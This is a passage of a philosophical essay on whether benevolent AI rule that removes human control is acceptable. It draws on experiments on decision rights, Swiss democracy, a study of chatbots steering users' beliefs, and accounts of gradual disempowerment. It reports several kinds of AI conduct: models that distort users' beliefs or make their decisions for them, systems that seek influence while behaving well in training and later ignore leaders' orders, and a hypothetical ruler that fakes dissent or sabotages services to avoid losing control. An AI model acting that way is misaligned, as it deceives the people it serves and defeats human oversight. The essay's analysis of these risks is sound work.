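Colburn offers a narrower test that avoids some of this difficulty. He thinks an influence undermines our autonomy when it is *covert*, meaning that it could not explain why we want something if we knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting some. If they learned why, they would have to find another reason for wanting ice cream or treat the want as an alien craving. By contrast, someone who plays the harp because a teacher showed her how beautiful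 it was can know this and carry on playing.

This divides variant C into two cases. If its schools persuade children by explaining how well the systems govern, the children can learn how they were persuaded and still agree. If the stories they grow up with make everyone who wants power look ridiculous, they might not stay indifferent to politics once they learn how they became so. Colburn treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is enough, and an openly one-sided education could meet that condition.

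Variant C also differs from an ordinary childhood in who influences the child. Most children hear conflicting things from parents, teachers, friends and books, and few of these influences have a stake in what the child later thinks of the government. In variant C, the systems that need people's approval also design the schools, the stories and the companions. Human governments have some of the same conflict of interest when they teach children to love the constitution, but they have never had so little competition from other influences.

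### What a founding vote can bind

The founders in variant B pass all three tests, so perhaps their vote can stand in for everyone's. We let people restrict their own future choices. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later orders. This seems acceptable because Ulysses chose the restraint for himself.

Even then, his later approval is hard to interpret. Elster observes that some couples marry to stop themselves from parting on a whim. They risk finding later that the difficulty of leaving is producing the attachment that once led them to marry.

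Ines never gave the order. The general question is whether one generation can bind the next, and Thomas Jefferson took it up in September 1789 in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He held that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", which means that they may use it and enjoy what it yields but may not tie it up for ever. He argued that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another, so it can't bind its successor.

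Jefferson argued that a majority of adults can bind society only while most of the adults alive when it made its decision are still living. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up and concluded that every law and constitution lapses after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces it for longer does so by force and not by right.

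Ines is fifty-two and was born eleven years after the vote, so by Jefferson's figures it expired when she was eight. People now live longer. If everyone lived to exactly 85 and the population stayed steady, half of those over 21 at the time of the vote would be dead after 32 years, and the vote would have lapsed when Ines was twenty-one. But if the systems cured ageing, most of the founders might never die, and by Jefferson's rule their vote would never lapse. His rule doesn't address Ines's complaint that she was born too late to take part, because it depends only on how many of the voters have died.

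Jefferson also wanted laws to expire unless people renewed them. He thought a power of repeal was not an adequate substitute, because factions, bribery and unfair representation can keep a law in force after most people have turned against it. Variant A gives people a power of repeal, since the systems stay unless a majority removes them. But Jefferson allowed that repeal might be enough under a government so well designed that the majority could always get its way, so he would have few remaining objections if the systems ran perfectly fair ballots.

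In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison objected that governments with expiry dates would breed factions and might leave a country without a government for a time. He also pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that debts may pay for things that benefit people not yet born, such as defeating an invader. He thought those who take the benefits owe something in return. Finally, he argued that we have to infer people's tacit assent to established laws when they express no dissent. Otherwise, nobody born into a society would be bound even by majority votes, because they never agreed to majority rule.

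Ines does owe the founders something for her health and the flood defences. But Madison thought the living should owe no more than the dead had advanced to them, and it is hard to see how any benefit could oblige all future people to obey forever. Her silence also proves little. She can object, but she can't leave a world government or end it, so she has little reason to speak up. Even if she did object, the founders' vote would still bind her.

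A defender can answer that the founders had to choose something for their descendants. If they had voted no, Ines would have grown up under human governments, with their wars and epidemics, and she wouldn't have chosen those either. This is true, and the harm could have been enormous. But the founders' yes was final, while a no would have left the next generation free to adopt the order, as long as the offer stayed open.

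### When the provider shapes the preferences

Economists have their own version of the argument from approval, the *first welfare theorem*. It underlies Goldstein and Salib's point that an ideal market leaves no way to help one person without hurting another. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) examines the theorem's assumptions about the people in the market.

The theorem requires markets for everything that matters, buyers and sellers too small to set prices, and people who could always do with a little more of something. Its proof is short:

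1. Suppose that some other distribution of goods would be better for Ines and worse for nobody.
2. Ines would have bought her share of it already if she could, so at current prices it must cost more than what she has now.
3. Nobody else's new share can cost less than what they have, since they could then have afforded something that they liked better.
4. So the new distribution costs more in total than the present one. But at these prices the economy can't produce anything worth more, so the supposed improvement is impossible.

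All of this assumes that preferences are fixed and come from outside the market. If a company can change what Ines wants, she may still buy the best things she can afford, judged by her new wants, but we can't tell from this whether the change was good for her.

Perrier therefore restates the theorem with extra conditions. The most relevant is that no person, firm or AI system can manipulate another's autonomy, beliefs or way of forming preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. His example is an AI company that sells a cheap service and also steers its customers' attention and desires. The market for the service may work perfectly while the customers end up worse off. Taxes, liability or regulation might repair the damage. If the condition fails, the outcome might still be efficient, but the theorem no longer proves that it is.

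One objection is that economists could count autonomy among the things people want. Perrier answers that people may want autonomy, but that it is also a condition under which they form all their other wants. If a provider stops people from wanting a say, a count of satisfied wants will not show the loss.

Perrier's theorem assumes that autonomy matters rather than proving it. It treats satisfying a want that someone else has planted as worth less than satisfying one's own, which a hedonist would reject. His comparisons also hold institutions fixed, so meeting every condition would show only that an order distributed things efficiently given its way of governing, not that people were better off than they would be in variant A. In variant C, moreover, the institutions that should govern the manipulation are the systems that carry it out.

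People's approval of an order is weaker evidence that it is sound if their upbringing would make them approve of it either way. Suppose an observer thinks an order is equally likely to be sound or to have a serious hidden flaw. If people would approve of a sound order 95 per cent of the time and a flawed one 30 per cent of the time, their approval raises the chance that the order is sound from 50 to 76 per cent. If their upbringing would make them approve 95 per cent of the time in either case, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

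So approval in variant C is not evidence either way about whether the order has failed. The systems could make it informative again by giving up some control, for example by letting people outside their influence run some of the schools. If pupils from those schools approved of the order just as often as other pupils, a critic would have to take the result seriously.

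## Experiments and surveys on the value of control

Researchers have studied control on a small scale, though nobody can yet compare pupils from inside and outside an order like variant C. They have measured what people will give up to keep making a decision themselves, let groups vote on their own rules, and compared regions with different voting rights. Others have given nursing-home residents more decisions to make, or looked at what happens when people hand personal decisions to an AI system.

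How much this evidence matters depends on one's theory. Experiments can help show whether people feel worse without control, which matters to a hedonist, and whether they want it and how badly, which matters to a desire theorist. But republicans don't rest their complaint on anyone's feelings, so no experiment could refute it, and none could settle whether control matters for people who never miss it. The "rulers" in these studies were other participants, a computer choosing at random, Swiss cantons, the manager of a nursing home and a chatbot that makes mistakes. None of them resembled the systems in the test order, and nobody has observed life under a ruler that was certain to stay good.

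### Paying to keep a decision

People often want control because they expect to choose better for themselves than someone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, wanted to know whether people still value control once that motive is out of the way. In their experiment, one participant could make a decision about a risky project herself or hand it to a partner whose interests differed from hers. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put into making the project succeed. The method had two stages:

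1. The participant named the least effort her partner would have to make before she would hand over the decision. At exactly that level, she should have been indifferent between the gamble she faced if she kept control and the gamble she faced if she gave it up.
2. Later she saw both gambles again, with the same chances and payoffs but no decision attached. For each one, she named the sum of money she would accept instead.

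If she cared only about money and risk, the two sums should match. Suppose she would accept 18 francs in place of the first gamble and 21 francs in place of the second. Then she required the second gamble to be worth 3 francs more before she would give up the decision. A dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because she priced both gambles herself.

A large majority of participants valued control for its own sake in this way, and the average premium was about 17 per cent, as in the example. That is a noticeable amount, but the stakes were small, and someone who would give up a sixth of a modest gamble's value to stay in control might not give up a cure for a tumour to do so.

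The experiment alone doesn't show why people liked being in charge. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) extended it in France and Japan to separate three possible motives: not wanting to depend on someone else's decision, wanting power over others, and wanting to rely on oneself. Participants in both countries put a significant value on control, and self-reliance was the only motive that contributed significantly.

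This result may disappoint republicans, because the motive closest to their complaint, the wish not to depend on another person's choices, made no significant difference. It may still have had a small effect that the experiment missed. The finding fits better with the view that a good life includes doing things oneself.

The laboratory evidence also gives little support to the case for voting. Participants who kept control carried out their own decisions, but Ines would be voting with a million others, and her vote would almost never decide the outcome. The control that people paid for in the laboratory is more like her control over her cello lessons, which the test order lets her keep.

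### Rules people choose and rules imposed on them

Experiments on groups come closer to testing co-authorship. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, asked whether a rule works better when the people who live under it voted for it. Farmers, for example, are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves, but that may be because groups that adopt a rule contain more people who would have kept it anyway.

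To get round this problem, they put 276 undergraduates at Brown University into groups of four to play a game for money. In each round, two players each chose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two cheats earned 40 each, but a cheat who met a cooperator earned 60 and left the other player with 10. After ten rounds, everyone voted on a fine that would cut the payoff for cheating a cooperator from 60 points to 48. A computer then chose at random whether to count a group's votes. If the votes didn't count, the computer imposed or withheld the fine at random. The players then learned what had happened.

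Because everyone had voted, the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and now faced the same fine, and who differed only in whether their group's votes had counted. These are the shares who cooperated in the next round:

| How the player had voted | Fine chosen by the group | Fine imposed by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

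So counting the votes made a large difference to people who had wanted the fine and none to those who hadn't, at least at first. Only 17 players had voted against a fine that their group then chose, so a modest effect on them could easily have gone unnoticed. Ines wanted to keep the harbour, so if her town had voted to close it, she would have been in the bottom row.

Trust may explain the result. Even with the fine, cooperating paid better than cheating only for a player who was about 94 per cent sure that the other player would cooperate too. Choosing a rule as a group may make people more confident that others will follow it. The researchers ruled out a simpler explanation, that the result of the vote merely gave players information about one another.

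Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the earlier finding with a new statistical method and then tried a task in which nobody depended on anyone else. Participants added up sets of five two-digit numbers. Some groups voted on whether to switch from a flat fee to payment for each correct answer, and a computer decided for the others. Helping to choose the pay scheme had no effect on how many sums people got right. The researchers suggest that voting may change behaviour only where people have to anticipate what others will do.

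If that is right, voting helps a village that shares an irrigation channel, because the channel works only if the neighbours cooperate. Voting would help much less in the test order, where the barrier keeps out the sea whatever the townspeople think of it. It would matter more if the systems left the building of the barrier to the town's engineers. But both experiments measured behaviour in a laboratory for about an hour at most, and neither could show whether having a say makes anyone's life go better.

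### Direct democracy and satisfaction in Switzerland

Switzerland offers a way to look for such an effect outside the laboratory, because its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose laws, block them or stop public spending by popular vote. Frey and Stutzer (1999), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, scored each canton from 1 to 6 on these rights. They compared the scores with a 1992 survey in which 6,134 residents rated their satisfaction with life.

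With age, income, employment and other differences between people held constant, each extra point on the scale of rights went with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share who were completely satisfied. Moving from the lowest income group to the next had about the same effect. The difference in rights between Geneva, which had the weakest, and Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest, went with a gap of 11 percentage points in that share. For comparison, unemployment lowered it by 21 percentage points.

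To test whether people in the more democratic cantons were happier simply because they had better policies, Frey and Stutzer looked at foreign residents, who live under the same policies but generally can't vote on them. An extra point on the scale went with a rise of 3.4 percentage points among Swiss citizens and 1.0 among foreigners. If good policies benefit both groups equally, about 70 per cent of the gain for citizens comes from being able to take part.

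This comparison is clever but fragile. The survey included only 743 foreigners, and when Frey and Stutzer tested the difference between the two groups directly, it was not statistically significant even at the weakest level they use. Foreigners may also gain less from local policies for other reasons, such as speaking the language less well or planning to leave.

Later research casts doubt on the main finding too. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democracy, and people there also report lower satisfaction, so the apparent effect of voting rights might be a cultural difference. Frey and Stutzer had checked for this, and their result held. But Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues took language into account with newer data in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008), and they found no robust link overall and no effect of direct democracy within the language groups.

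Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, used a 2006 survey and a method better suited to comparing people who live in the same few cantons. They too found no substantial effect on life satisfaction. They did find some evidence that people are more satisfied with *how democracy works* where citizens use their rights more, while having the rights on paper mattered less.

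Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, use the term *procedural utility* for the benefit people get from how a decision is made, apart from its result. They report that people gain more from having the right to participate, which gives them a feeling of self-determination and influence, than from actually participating.

The disagreement bears on variant A, where people can dismiss the systems but never have. If people are more satisfied because they have a right, they could benefit from the ballot without ever dismissing the systems. If the benefit comes from using the right, a ballot every ten years may do little for them, especially if everybody knows the result in advance. Strong rights and frequent use don't always go together. Geneva had the weakest rights on Frey and Stutzer's scale, but it was one of the three cantons with the most popular initiatives between 1990 and 2005.

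People may also care about how others make decisions without wanting to make those decisions themselves. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter cite research by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who found that most Americans don't care much about politics and don't want a more direct voice in it. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also found that these Americans often care more about how government reaches a decision than about the decision itself. Many people like this might be content with the test order, as long as they believed its systems decided fairly.

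The Swiss evidence is also limited because every canton is a democracy. Even the citizens of Geneva elect their government and can start a popular initiative. So if extra rights make no difference to satisfaction, this shows only that they add little for people who can already vote, and we can infer almost nothing from it about people who can't.

### Choice in a nursing home

People in nursing homes can lose much of their control over daily life while others look after them well, so their situation is closer to Ines's. In the 1970s, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran an experiment on 91 residents of a home in Connecticut. The manager told residents on one floor that they could decide for themselves how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. Each could choose a plant to look after and which night to watch a film. On another floor, he stressed how much the staff wanted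 to do for the residents. These residents also received plants, but the nurses watered the plants, and the staff told the residents which night their film was on.

Three weeks later, Langer and Rodin reported that 93 per cent of the first group had improved overall, while 71 per cent of the second had got worse. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

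The deaths made the study famous, but the numbers are too small to support much. If the two floors had the same underlying death rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. Langer and Rodin first reported a much more impressive statistic and later published a correction. They also assigned the treatments by floor rather than by person, so a better nurse or a bout of flu on one floor could have affected the result. The first group received several things at once, including a plant to care for and an encouraging talk, so nobody can tell how much of any benefit came from choice.

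Even if we take the result at face value, it supports less control than critics of the test order want. The residents didn't run the home or choose its manager. He gave them their choices and could have taken them back, much as the systems could with Ines's mornings. The experiment suggests that a kind ruler should leave people plenty to decide and look after, but not that they need the power to remove the ruler.

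A related study by the psychologist Richard Schulz suggests that taking control away may itself be harmful. He arranged for students to visit retirement home residents and let some residents decide when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Others knew in advance when a visitor was coming, and both groups did better than residents whose visitors came at random. But after the visits ended, those two groups declined sharply, while the rest stayed much as they were.

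If the same thing happened on a larger scale, the people who handed power to the AI systems might suffer more from losing it than their grandchildren, who never had it. A hedonist would then count the loss of control as a harm of the transition that might fade within a lifetime. A critic who thinks control matters even when nobody misses it would say the grandchildren had lost just as much but had nothing to compare their lives with.

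### How people rate an AI that decides for them

Some people already let AI systems make personal decisions for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns in them.

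The study treats people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In some conversations, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agents were persecuting them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote one romantic message after another for a user who seemed to send them unchanged.

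Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort a user's beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. But moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people's own judgement matters most, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true for false beliefs, value judgements and actions.

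The pattern changed when users seemed to have actually acted or judged against their own values. Those conversations got much lower ratings than average, probably because the signs of harm often included regret. After sending messages the chatbot had written, some users said things like "it wasn't me". But where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. A man who loses his girlfriend after sending a scripted message can see that something went wrong, but if the chatbot has falsely convinced him that his colleagues are spying on him, he is more likely to be grateful for the warning.

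This is some of the most direct evidence on whether people notice when an AI takes over their judgement. It suggests that they notice when they dislike the result and may otherwise approve, as one would expect of a diagnostic failure.

The evidence has several weaknesses, though. Users chose which conversations to rate, and people who rate chatbot conversations may be unusual. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user might have liked everything except the part that worried the researchers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgement. The classifier also made mistakes. When the researchers used it to find users who treated Claude as their master, it also flagged some who had told Claude to call *them* master. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale, but many of those could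 still have been off by one step.

Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If people do want someone else to decide, a desire theorist has to count this in the test order's favour. The users' regret suggests that this desire can fade once people see the consequences, but they regretted bad advice, and the systems in the test order would have given them good advice.

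By the study's definition, Ines isn't disempowered. She has true beliefs about the harbour, she knows what she values, and she acted on it when she wrote her objection. In a similar example from the paper, someone who cares about a forest asks a chatbot to draft her public comment on a plan to clear it, and she is disempowered because the draft misstates her view. If she had written the comment herself and the authorities had cleared the forest anyway, she would not count as disempowered. Sharma and colleagues leave the loss of options in society at large to future research, so their results bear less on the plain test order than on variant C, where the systems shape what people value.

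The ratings also matter because companies use people's preferences to train AI systems, often through a *preference model*, a program that learns to predict which replies people will like and then scores new ones. To test whether such a program would encourage disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke them, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that a standard preference model scored highest. These were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random. Using the model therefore had little effect on how often the chatbot took over people's decisions, whereas using raw user ratings might have made this more common.

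If the systems in variant C used ratings like these to check whether they were influencing people too much, they would detect little beyond the advice that people regretted.

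## How control could be lost while living standards rise

Variant B begins with a vote, but a society could also reach the test order without anyone deciding to. Suppose a town's harbour board starts asking AI systems for flood forecasts because their forecasts are better than its own. A few years later, the systems draft the plans and the board mostly signs them. When the engineers retire, the town doesn't replace them. Eventually the board meets only once a year and makes no decisions. Every step saves money and probably lives, and nobody can tell exactly when the town stopped running its harbour.

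*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that an entire civilisation could lose control in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to do the work, so they can't neglect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that we underrate the second reason because we have never seen a society that could run without people's work. AI that replaced people would weaken both. This could happen without any AI system seizing or even seeking power, if firms, governments and individuals just kept choosing whatever worked best for them.

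### An economy, a culture and a state that no longer need people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. So the economy is mostly people making things for other people, who can buy them because they are paid for their own work. If AI systems did that work better and more cheaply, a firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs that machines were about to take, which would speed up the change. Wages would shrink as a share of national income, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

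Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. Suppose their spending falls from 70 per cent of the economy to 7 per cent while the economy grows a hundredfold. They can then buy ten times as much as before, which household income figures would show as a large gain, although their share of total demand is only a tenth of what it was.

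Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs survived only if people passed them on. A custom that ruined the communities practising it tended to disappear along with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote and passed on much of the culture. A small example is Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models could then play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The character did little damage, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

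Human culture could flourish even if humans lost control. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but which remain marginal in the countries around them. Ines's cello lessons could thrive in the same way.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence did much to make governments more responsive to their people. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems generated most of the tax revenue, staffed the police and drafted the laws, other governments might become more like rentier states. Crime and corruption might fall and public services improve. Elections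 might continue, but politicians would rely on the systems to work out which laws to pass and what existing ones meant.

Using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one can create new problems. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would come to depend on the state while the state stopped depending on them. Laws against harmful AI-made culture would give officials more power over what citizens see and hear. More direct democracy would give that culture more influence over the state, through the voters it had persuaded. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

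Kulveit and colleagues support this account with mechanisms and historical parallels, which make it plausible but don't show how likely it is. The worst outcomes they describe also differ from the test order, because institutions that neither needed people nor had any goodwill towards them would be unlikely to keep meeting everyone's needs. In the test order, goodwill replaces dependence as the reason institutions meet those needs. Someone who cares only about welfare will therefore ask whether the goodwill can last, while a republican will object to having to rely on it.

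### Would voters prevent it?

Goldstein and Salib think this argument underrates democracy. Voters don't want to starve, so if AI displaced most workers, nearly everyone would demand redistribution. People who received a large share of the wealth would remain the economy's main customers, so their wishes would still shape what it produced, even if AI did the work.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with rentier states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, used the term for states that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. A typical Gulf state owns its oil. Goldstein and Salib argue that if citizens owned the AI systems, the state would still depend on citizens for revenue. Owners could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to halt production, much as workers can strike today. Norway has great oil wealth, but its government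 is responsive because it needs both voters' consent and private companies' help.

Much then depends on who owns the AI, and Goldstein and Salib think *Gradual Disempowerment* gives this question too little attention. A government might own one dominant system, a few companies might compete, cheap models might spread ownership widely, or AI agents might own themselves and sell their labour. Tax policy can influence the outcome, since people who receive generous transfers can buy a stake. Even if one private company owned everything, a majority could vote to regulate or expropriate it.

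Finally, human work might keep its value. Even if AI systems were better than people at everything, a shop might still hire a person to keep its accounts because the systems were worth more in other work. Wages would depend on what the systems could earn elsewhere in the time they would need to do the person's job, so wages might rise as the systems improved. But wages could fall below what people need to live on if people and machines competed for the same scarce energy or land.

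The reply makes mass starvation in a working democracy look unlikely, but it is less convincing about control. An owner's threat to halt production works only if she can carry it out, and she may not be able to if AI systems run both the factory and the police. A vote to expropriate a company likewise needs somebody other than the company's own systems to enforce it. Norway's example suggests that oil wealth needn't ruin an established democracy, since Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. But people still staff its rigs, ministries and army, so it is weak evidence about a democracy in which nobody's work is needed. Ownership can also come to give owners less power. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

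The form of redistribution therefore matters as much as its size. Townspeople who owned the pumps behind the tidal barrier, and knew how to stop and start them, would have some power over whoever governed them, which a monthly payment would not give them. Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets is about people as customers, but Ines could be a very rich customer and still have no say in what became of her town.

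### When the figures look good

Voters can throw out a bad government only if they notice that things are going badly. In *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives an early reason to doubt that they would. He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals we can measure quickly. For example, you can try a hundred messages to get Bob to vote for Alice and keep the one that works, but you can't quickly measure whether you have helped him work out if he *should* vote for her.

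The same gap separates reported crime from actual crime, reported satisfaction from a good life, and wealth on paper from real control over resources. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap by making measurable goals much easier to reach. Police forces might reduce complaints by hiding their failures. Advisers might convince investors that their money was changing the world. People would correct the measures until the job became too complicated, then leave that to trial and error too. A country that slowed down would fall behind, and looking prosperous would itself be one of the goals.

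He thought people really would get richer for a time, and that there might never be a moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong. In a second part of his argument, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, because systems with that goal have a reason to behave well in training. Political or military leaders might then give an order and find that nothing happens.

In 2019 Christiano described a possible future, and the findings of Sharma and colleagues support him only in part. Users liked conversations that seemed to have misled them, but a standard preference model did not favour disempowering replies.

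His world differs from the test order, whose systems really do prevent floods and cure tumours, but people in either might see the same figures. Ines reads that the barrier will protect forty thousand homes. A system that aimed only to look successful would have reported the same thing, so she can't tell from official statistics which world she lives in.

### Influence now and the chance of keeping it

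People could also have plenty of influence today and be close to losing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which appeared in October 2026, uses separate quantities for these two things. The first, *H*, describes how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for a great deal. The second, *Q*, is the probability that people will *avoid* losing that influence for good, given some hazardous process *F*, such as a gradual handover to AI. So

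*P*(permanent loss | *F*) = 1 − *Q*,

and a low *Q* is bad news.

Suppose a town lets AI systems run everything for six months after a flood, while its officials stand ready to take over. Its *H* is low, but its *Q* may be close to 1. A second town votes on every important question, but it has closed its engineering school and relies on AI systems to count the votes and carry out the results. It has a high *H*, though its *Q* may be low. The second town would score higher on a survey asking residents how much say they have.

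*Q* also means little without a stated time period. If the chance of permanent loss is 1 per cent a year, *Q* is about 90 per cent over ten years and 37 per cent over a hundred. Neither number can show that people have already lost their influence for good, which would require explaining why they could never get it back. *H* has no agreed scale and does not specify whose influence counts or over which decisions.

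In variant B, *H* probably peaked on the day of the founding vote, when people debated honestly and decided the future of the world. Their yes vote made the loss permanent. In variant A, *H* is modest between ballots, and *Q* depends on whether people could still govern themselves if they dismissed the systems. In the plain test order, the loss is permanent by definition, so there is nothing to forecast.

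### Four signs of lost control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated the laws have become. These figures would help people follow a drift. But they mainly measure how much the systems do, and a society could delegate a great deal and still be able to take it back. The positions in the debate over the test order suggest four more direct questions:

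1. When did people last reverse a major decision against the AI systems' advice?
2. Could people run hospitals, water and power without the systems?
3. Can critics get information that the systems did not select?
4. Can a group leave and live under different rules?

Republicans will care most about the first, because it is evidence of contestability. A long record without reversals is ambiguous, since the systems may have been right, but people who are free to disagree usually do so now and then. If a town with real power rejected the systems' advice on one major question in fifty, it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of accepting 200 such recommendations in a row. An observer who saw that record should suspect either that people have stopped judging for themselves or that their judgement has no effect.

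The second question is about Mill's and Tocqueville's worry that people who never manage anything forget how. A town could test whether this has happened by switching off its AI systems at one hospital for a week each year. Patients would probably get worse care that week, so the systems might advise against the test.

Critics need independent information to find mistakes that an order has had from the start. Ines could check the reasoning about the barrier but not whether the systems had left out a better plan. A tide gauge she and her neighbours had built would help a little, and a second team of planners would help more. Leaving would protect the people who left and give everyone else another way of life to compare with their own, as Mill hoped experiments in living would.

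| Sign | Variant A: a ballot every ten years | Variant B: one founding vote | Variant C: the order shapes wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major reversal | None so far | None since the founding | None, and few people want one |
| Running services unaided | Only if people stay in practice | The founders could, but their descendants may not | Doubtful, as few people want to take part |
| Independent information | The ballot alone doesn't guarantee it | The founders had it, but Ines may not | Poor, because the systems tell no lies but choose what children hear |
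| Leaving | No | No | No |

Variant A does worse than one might expect. Its ballot is an advantage, but a minority that wants to live differently must first persuade most of the world to dismiss the systems. To do so safely, the majority would need skills and information that a ballot doesn't provide.

The systems in the test order don't want to deceive anyone, but people testing a ruler can't assume that. A clever ruler could fake reversals by recommending a plan it didn't want and letting the town reject it. Observers should therefore give more weight to reversals that reduce the ruler's power, such as a decision to end its control of the hospitals. Independent information is probably the easiest sign to fake, because a ruler could run several sources that seemed to disagree. A ruler could also let dissenters leave for a place where they were bound to fail, which would discourage others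 from following.

Running essential services would be the hardest to fake, because a power failure is obvious. But a ruler might still secretly help people run them, or sabotage the attempt to make people lose confidence in themselves. People would need equipment they could inspect and repair, and enough practice to recognise interference.

### What companies and governments demand now

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully live up to them. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changes include guidance on supporting human correction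 and on strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use what it knows of her priorities, but should show her those assumptions and let her correct them.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what a future society should choose, risks paternalism. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its forecast of her decision as a decision she has made. By this standard, the systems running the test order could not replace a vote on the harbour with an accurate prediction of the result. Models must also support attempts to correct them or shut them down.

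OpenAI's rule on self-restraint conflicts with variant B. Under the rule, a user who has asked a model not to let her order sweets can cancel that instruction later, because her newer command overrides the older one. thezvi would let people make such commitments harder to cancel, but even that would cover only restraints people choose for themselves, and the founders imposed Ines's on her.

The Model Spec thus protects the user's agency and human control of the model. Its older rules against severe harm, which thezvi reports are unchanged, guard against catastrophic failure. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids its models from ever helping with crimes against humanity. The document does less for contestability, because OpenAI writes the rules, developers work within them, and users have the least authority. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI (2026) argues against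 leaving control of AI to a few people, but a republican would ask who can overrule OpenAI.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the company's written principles for its models, emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action, according to thezvi. Making the system good protects people's welfare as long as the approach works. But the test order's systems already have a good character, so character alone wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to depending on it. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* notes that Anthropic also leaves open whether its models have moral status. If they do, their interests count alongside Ines's.

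Microsoft takes the opposite view in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which denies that its models are conscious. The code's overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Models must accept interruption and shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than break the code. They may not communicate in ways that people can't readily understand, even with other AI systems, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Microsoft also plans to test whether its models refuse to make high-stakes personal decisions for users. The code therefore protects both human control and people's agency in their private lives. But Microsoft has not yet trained any model on it, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for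 its AI models* (2026) reports that a revised version should guide development from 2027.

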